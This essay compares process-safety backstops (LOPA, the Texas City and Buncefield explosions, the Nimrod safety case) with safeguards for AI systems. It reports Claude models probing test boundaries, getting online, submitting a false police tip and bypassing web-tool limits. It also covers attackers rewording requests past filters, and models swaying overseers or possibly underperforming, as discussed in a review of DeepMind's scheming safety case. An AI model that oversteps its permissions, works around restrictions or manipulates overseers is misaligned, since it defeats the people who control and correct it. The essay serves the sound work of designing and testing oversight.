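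Anthropic stopped all of its hacking tests on 23 July. It later paused some training and reassigned some teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also built an automatic monitor to detect models probing the edge of a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains. This is a better order than in Tempe, where the software waited for the human before it braked, but the monitor can still miss things, as other filters do.

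### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described more cases. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and it considered the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

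In these cases the models had live access to the web. The safeguards against real harm were limits on the models' tools, the websites' own restrictions, and the models' willingness to stop when they met either. That willingness was the weak point, because a restriction gives little protection against a model that tries to work around it.

Detection was again slow. Fortune reported in October that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

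*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The UK institute has also stopped enabling internet access by default in its hacking tests. A closed connection is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to behave, provided someone checks that it is closed. But sealed tests are less realistic, since a model that will work on the open web after its release may behave differently in them.

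The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. It is unclear whether the AI Act applies. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers testing models before release, when developers switch off other safeguards and depend most on the test boundary.

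## What must be shown before a backstop is counted on?

Process engineers count on a backstop only if someone can show that it deals with the specific hazard, works independently of whatever has already failed, is dependable enough, and leaves evidence that others can check. They give little credit to human action or to equipment that nobody tests. In some industries, companies collect this evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case can give false assurance, as the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft did. The same four criteria can apply to AI filters and human reviewers, but attackers and frequent updates make their past results a weaker guide to future performance than a valve's.

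### When a layer earns credit

Layers of protection analysis, or LOPA, began inside several companies, which published papers on it in 1997, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026). AIChE dates a standard book on the method to 2001. The analyst multiplies the rate of the initiating event by each layer's probability of failure, as in the earlier arithmetic, and compares the resulting accident rate with a target.

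Suppose a fuel tank starts to overfill once in 10 years. An operator who hears an alarm fails to stop the filling 1 time in 10, and an automatic shutoff fails 1 time in 100. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the alarm and the shutoff share a level sensor, the analyst can count only one of them. Counting the shutoff alone gives one overflow in 1,000 years. If the same sensor also caused the overfilling, the analyst can count neither.

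GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* applies four tests to a low-level alarm on a pressurized separator, where too little liquid would expose weaker downstream equipment to high pressure. The alarm is specific because it measures the separator's liquid level. It is independent because its connections and hardware are separate from those of the controller whose failure causes the low level. It is capable because it is available at least 90% of the time, and auditable because staff can inspect it routinely.

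British engineers tightened their use of LOPA after an overflowing tank led to the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. The guidance that followed, the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, requires a layer to be complete, meaning that it must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. An alarm with nobody to answer it is only part of a layer. The camera that filmed Uber's safety drivers was also only part of one, because supervisors rarely watched the video.

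The guidance limits the credit for an operator who responds to an alarm on the ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk, which means a miss rate of 1 in 10. Occasional, ad hoc checks get no credit. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), allows a claim above tenfold only if the alarm and the response together meet the stricter standard for safety systems. According to Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, HSE refuses all credit if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor, stops the process through another layer's equipment, or has other demands on their time. Uber's driver had to record events as well as watch the road, so under this rule Uber could not have claimed any credit for her.

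*LOPA and Human Reliability* reports that some companies never count a human response as a safety layer, partly because they find human error rates hard to measure. *Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026) takes the more useful position that a company may count on a human response if it tests how often people succeed and retrains them periodically.

The Process Safety Leadership Group also covers part of question 5, whether trust in a layer weakens other precautions. Some operators set their own alarms to tell them when a tank is nearly full. The group tells analysts to find out whether operators depend on these alarms to decide when to act, because an operator who waits for the alarm is no longer a separate check.

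### Why testing matters

Suppose that a standby device develops hidden faults at a constant rate of λ a year, and that a test every T years finds and fixes them all. The chance that the device has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives:

Average probability of failure on demand = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, the result is close to λT/2, the simplified version Chambers gives. The factor of 1/2 is there because a fault is about equally likely to arise at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The table shows results for a device with λ = 0.05.

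| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Chance that it has failed just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 1 year | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 4 years | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 10 years | 0.21 | 0.39 |

The device is equally well made in every row, but testing it monthly instead of once a decade makes it about 100 times less likely to fail when needed. After four years without a test, it can barely be credited with a tenfold reduction in risk.

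The smoke alarms in Dallas are a rough example, as 22% still worked after about ten years. If they had failed at a constant rate, λ would be about 0.15 a year, and the average alarm would not have been working for nearly half the decade. Testing the alarms yearly and promptly replacing failed ones would have cut that to about 7% of the time. The constant rate is a simplification, since batteries age and people remove alarms.

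The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault. At BP's refinery in Texas City, technicians tested a critical high-level alarm every six months by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The float had a defect that probably kept the alarm from working, and testing it with the rod concealed the defect. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the alarm did not sound when the equipment overfilled before the 2005 explosion. For that fault, T was the time since anyone had last checked the float with liquid, possibly the alarm's entire time in service.

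If yearly tests find only 80% of the faults in the device in the table, the other 20% build up. Over ten years, its average probability of failure is about 0.02 from faults the tests can find and 0.05 from faults they cannot, or 0.07 in all. That is nearly three times what it would be if the tests found every fault. The weekly tests of the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer also missed faults, because they did not use the circuit that mattered in an emergency.

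### What the sums leave out

These calculations need failure rates, and nobody has good ones for events that are rare or new. The Process Safety Leadership Group prefers data from the operation under review, and warns that equipment may perform considerably worse there than in the manufacturer's trials. A company can produce a figure without any data, as the Therac-25's maker did with its 1 in 100 billion.

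According to Kroll and colleagues, Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, argues that accidents can happen even when no component has failed, because they arise from the way components, people and organizations interact. Multiplying component failure rates leaves out these interactions. If the Chemical Safety Board is right that the pipe ram's success at Macondo helped make the shear ram fail, an analyst could have known both rams' failure rates exactly and still have missed the danger.

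Practitioners concede some of this. Chambers says that layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is not well suited to complex systems, because dependent failures violate its assumptions, and that quantifying human reliability can distract engineers from making errors less likely.

Leveson's objection is a good reason to distrust a final figure such as once in 10,000 years, but a much weaker reason to distrust the rules for refusing credit. An engineer can refuse credit to a layer that shares a sensor with another, or to an operator who has no time to respond, without knowing any failure rate. LOPA is therefore more reliable for showing that a system has too little protection than for showing that it has enough.

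### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped into a bay and touched an exposed part of a very hot air duct.

The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 to find hazards of this kind. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. Those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems presented its part as finished, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work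 without reading BAE's reports.

The safety case was meant to be a backstop against hazards that everyone had overlooked. It missed this one, and once it existed, the ministry had less reason to look again.

Supporters of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was bad but the method is sound. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and closer to the people who run the equipment. Kroll and colleagues report that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a method for writing and examining such cases, want scepticism built in throughout to counter complacency and confirmation bias. A written case also commits an organization to definite claims that someone has to defend, which is harder to arrange when the reasons for confidence have not been written down.

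The reply is reasonable, but supporters of safety cases can call any one of them bad after it fails. An organization has to recognize a bad safety case beforehand, which the Nimrod's independent adviser did not do. Kroll and colleagues point to experiments in which appointed devil's advocates had limited effect when the rest of the group saw their dissent as a formality. They argue that a critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board similarly warns that the independent inspections several countries require offshore could, without a regulator involved, amount to one company paying another to say that it is safe.

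### A filter and a reviewer put to the test

A hypothetical company lets an AI agent manage its servers and wants to avoid permanently losing customers' data. The figures in this example are invented. Twenty times a year, the agent tries to delete something it should keep. A filter, a second AI model, checks each command and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. A human reviewer must approve the rest.

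The company assumes that the filter misses 1 harmful command in 100 and the reviewer misses 1 in 10, so it expects 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.02 losses a year. That is one loss in 50 years, which is exactly its target. An engineer would want answers to the questions below before accepting that figure.

| Test | Filter | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Has the company tried it on destructive commands, or only on offensive text? | Can the reviewer see which files a command will delete? |
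| Independent | Is it from the same model family as the agent? Does it read the agent's own explanation? | Does the reviewer see the filter's verdict, or rely on the agent's summary? |
| Dependable | How many of the agent's real mistakes does it miss? | How many planted harmful commands does the reviewer refuse on a normal shift? |
| Auditable | Does the company retest it after each update? | Does the company keep the results and act on them? |

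Suppose the filter blocks 44 planted commands in a row, all modelled on the agent's real mistakes. If the commands are a fair sample, the company can be 99% confident that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 10. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, it would have to block 459 in a row. The British guidance also limits automatic protection to a tenfold credit unless it meets the industry's standard for safety systems. A tenfold credit is therefore fair for this filter.

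The reviewer does worse, because she handles 100 requests a day between other tasks and reads only the agent's summary of each command. If the agent is wrong about what a folder contains, its summary will repeat the mistake. HSE would give no credit for a plant operator in that position, so the estimate becomes 20 × 0.1 × 1 = 2 losses a year, 100 times what the company believed.

The company could send her only the commands that delete data, show her the files concerned and hide the filter's verdict. It could also plant harmful commands among the real ones, using commands that the filter has missed, because the filter stops the others before they reach her. If she refuses 44 of these in a row, she too earns a tenfold credit, and the estimate falls to 0.2 losses a year, or one every five years, which is still ten times the target.

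A backup copy of the data, which the agent has no password for, could close the gap. Suppose the backup develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.05 a year, like the device described earlier. If staff test it every year by restoring the data from it, it fails 0.025 of the time, and the company can expect 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005 losses a year, or one in 200 years. If nobody tests it for ten years, the company can expect 0.042 losses a year, or about one in 24 years, and misses its target again.

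### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It addresses the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled people and an understanding of its own circumstances, known as situational awareness. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show enough of either.

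In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed DeepMind's argument as outsiders. The six reviewers spent about four person-months on it and followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was not safe.

One of the reviewers' main objections is that DeepMind relied on human oversight without justifying it. DeepMind thought a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing so. The reviewers found a short paragraph of analogy supporting this, but no worked examples or data. DeepMind also hadn't specified who would review the model's work, how fast they could step in, or how they would shut the model down.

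They offer two counterexamples in which nobody needed stealth, because ordinary controls let a single harmful change through. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

Barrett and colleagues argue that the comparison between a model and an employee is also weak. A model works faster than a person and can produce more than anyone can read. Many copies of it share the same flaws. It can also influence its overseers. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. If AI systems help write the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent of the systems it oversees.

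The two counterexamples, Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, are less decisive than the reviewers suggest. Both were accidents, so they do not show how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But DeepMind had made a strong claim, and the CrowdStrike case is enough to cast doubt on it. The objection to relying on oversight would stand even without these examples, because it was up to DeepMind to show that its overseers could do the job. Boeing had made a similar unproven assumption about its pilots.

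The reviewers also found that the tests provided less evidence than their number implied. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked essentially the same thing: whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim. DeepMind also had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed.

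Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing a clear argument that others could examine, and say the gaps reflect the state of the field. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything, yet they held it to the standard for a real deployment decision. Bloomfield helped develop the method they applied, and some of their complaints are about departures from its format. None of this weakens the point about oversight. The review also supports the defenders of safety cases, because the reviewers could find the unsupported premise only after DeepMind had written down its argument.

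### How far the comparison with AI goes

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that engineers must reinvent safety for it. They see familiar mistakes in current practice, such as handing safety over to filters and guard models, treating good benchmark scores as proof of safety, and producing documents that nobody uses to make decisions. That last mistake could also describe the Nimrod's safety case. Kroll and colleagues would rather remove a hazard than guard against it. In the server agent example, the company could take away the agent's permission to delete data.

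Unlike a valve or an O-ring, an AI system may face an attacker who keeps rewording a request until a filter lets it through. If the filter misses 1 attempt in 100 and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A miss rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to this risk, and attackers can share whatever works.

AI systems also change often, and an update can break a safeguard. Suppose a filter receives an update every month, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of silently disabling the block on some kind of harmful command. That is a hidden-failure rate of 0.24 a year, so with only a yearly test, the block would be missing about 11% of the time. Changes to the agent matter as much, because a filter that caught one version's mistakes may miss the next version's. DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for immediate successors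 within four months, but Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are working to build many of the abilities that would undermine it.

However, developers can test AI checks far more cheaply than engineers can test most physical safeguards. Drilling crews rarely test a shear ram by cutting pipe, but a company can run thousands of planted commands through an exact copy of its filter overnight and repeat this after every update. In the monthly-update example, daily tests that found every fault would reduce the 11% to about 0.03%.

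Models are easy to test many times, but this helps only with failures that testers think of, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Repeated testing is also of little use for human reviewers, who can't be copied and who tire if they face thousands of planted commands. Lessons from other industries about people and organizations therefore apply to AI better than those industries' failure rates do.

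Testing a backstop is of little use if managers can ignore bad results. Kroll and colleagues recommend a practice from large internet companies, where engineers and managers agree in advance on how much a service may fail. If it exceeds that limit, new features are postponed. Managers can often override the rule, but they must explain why in a written review, a requirement meant to discourage overrides. NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle's nozzle joint had no such deterrent, since Mulloy could keep waiving it without senior officials knowing.
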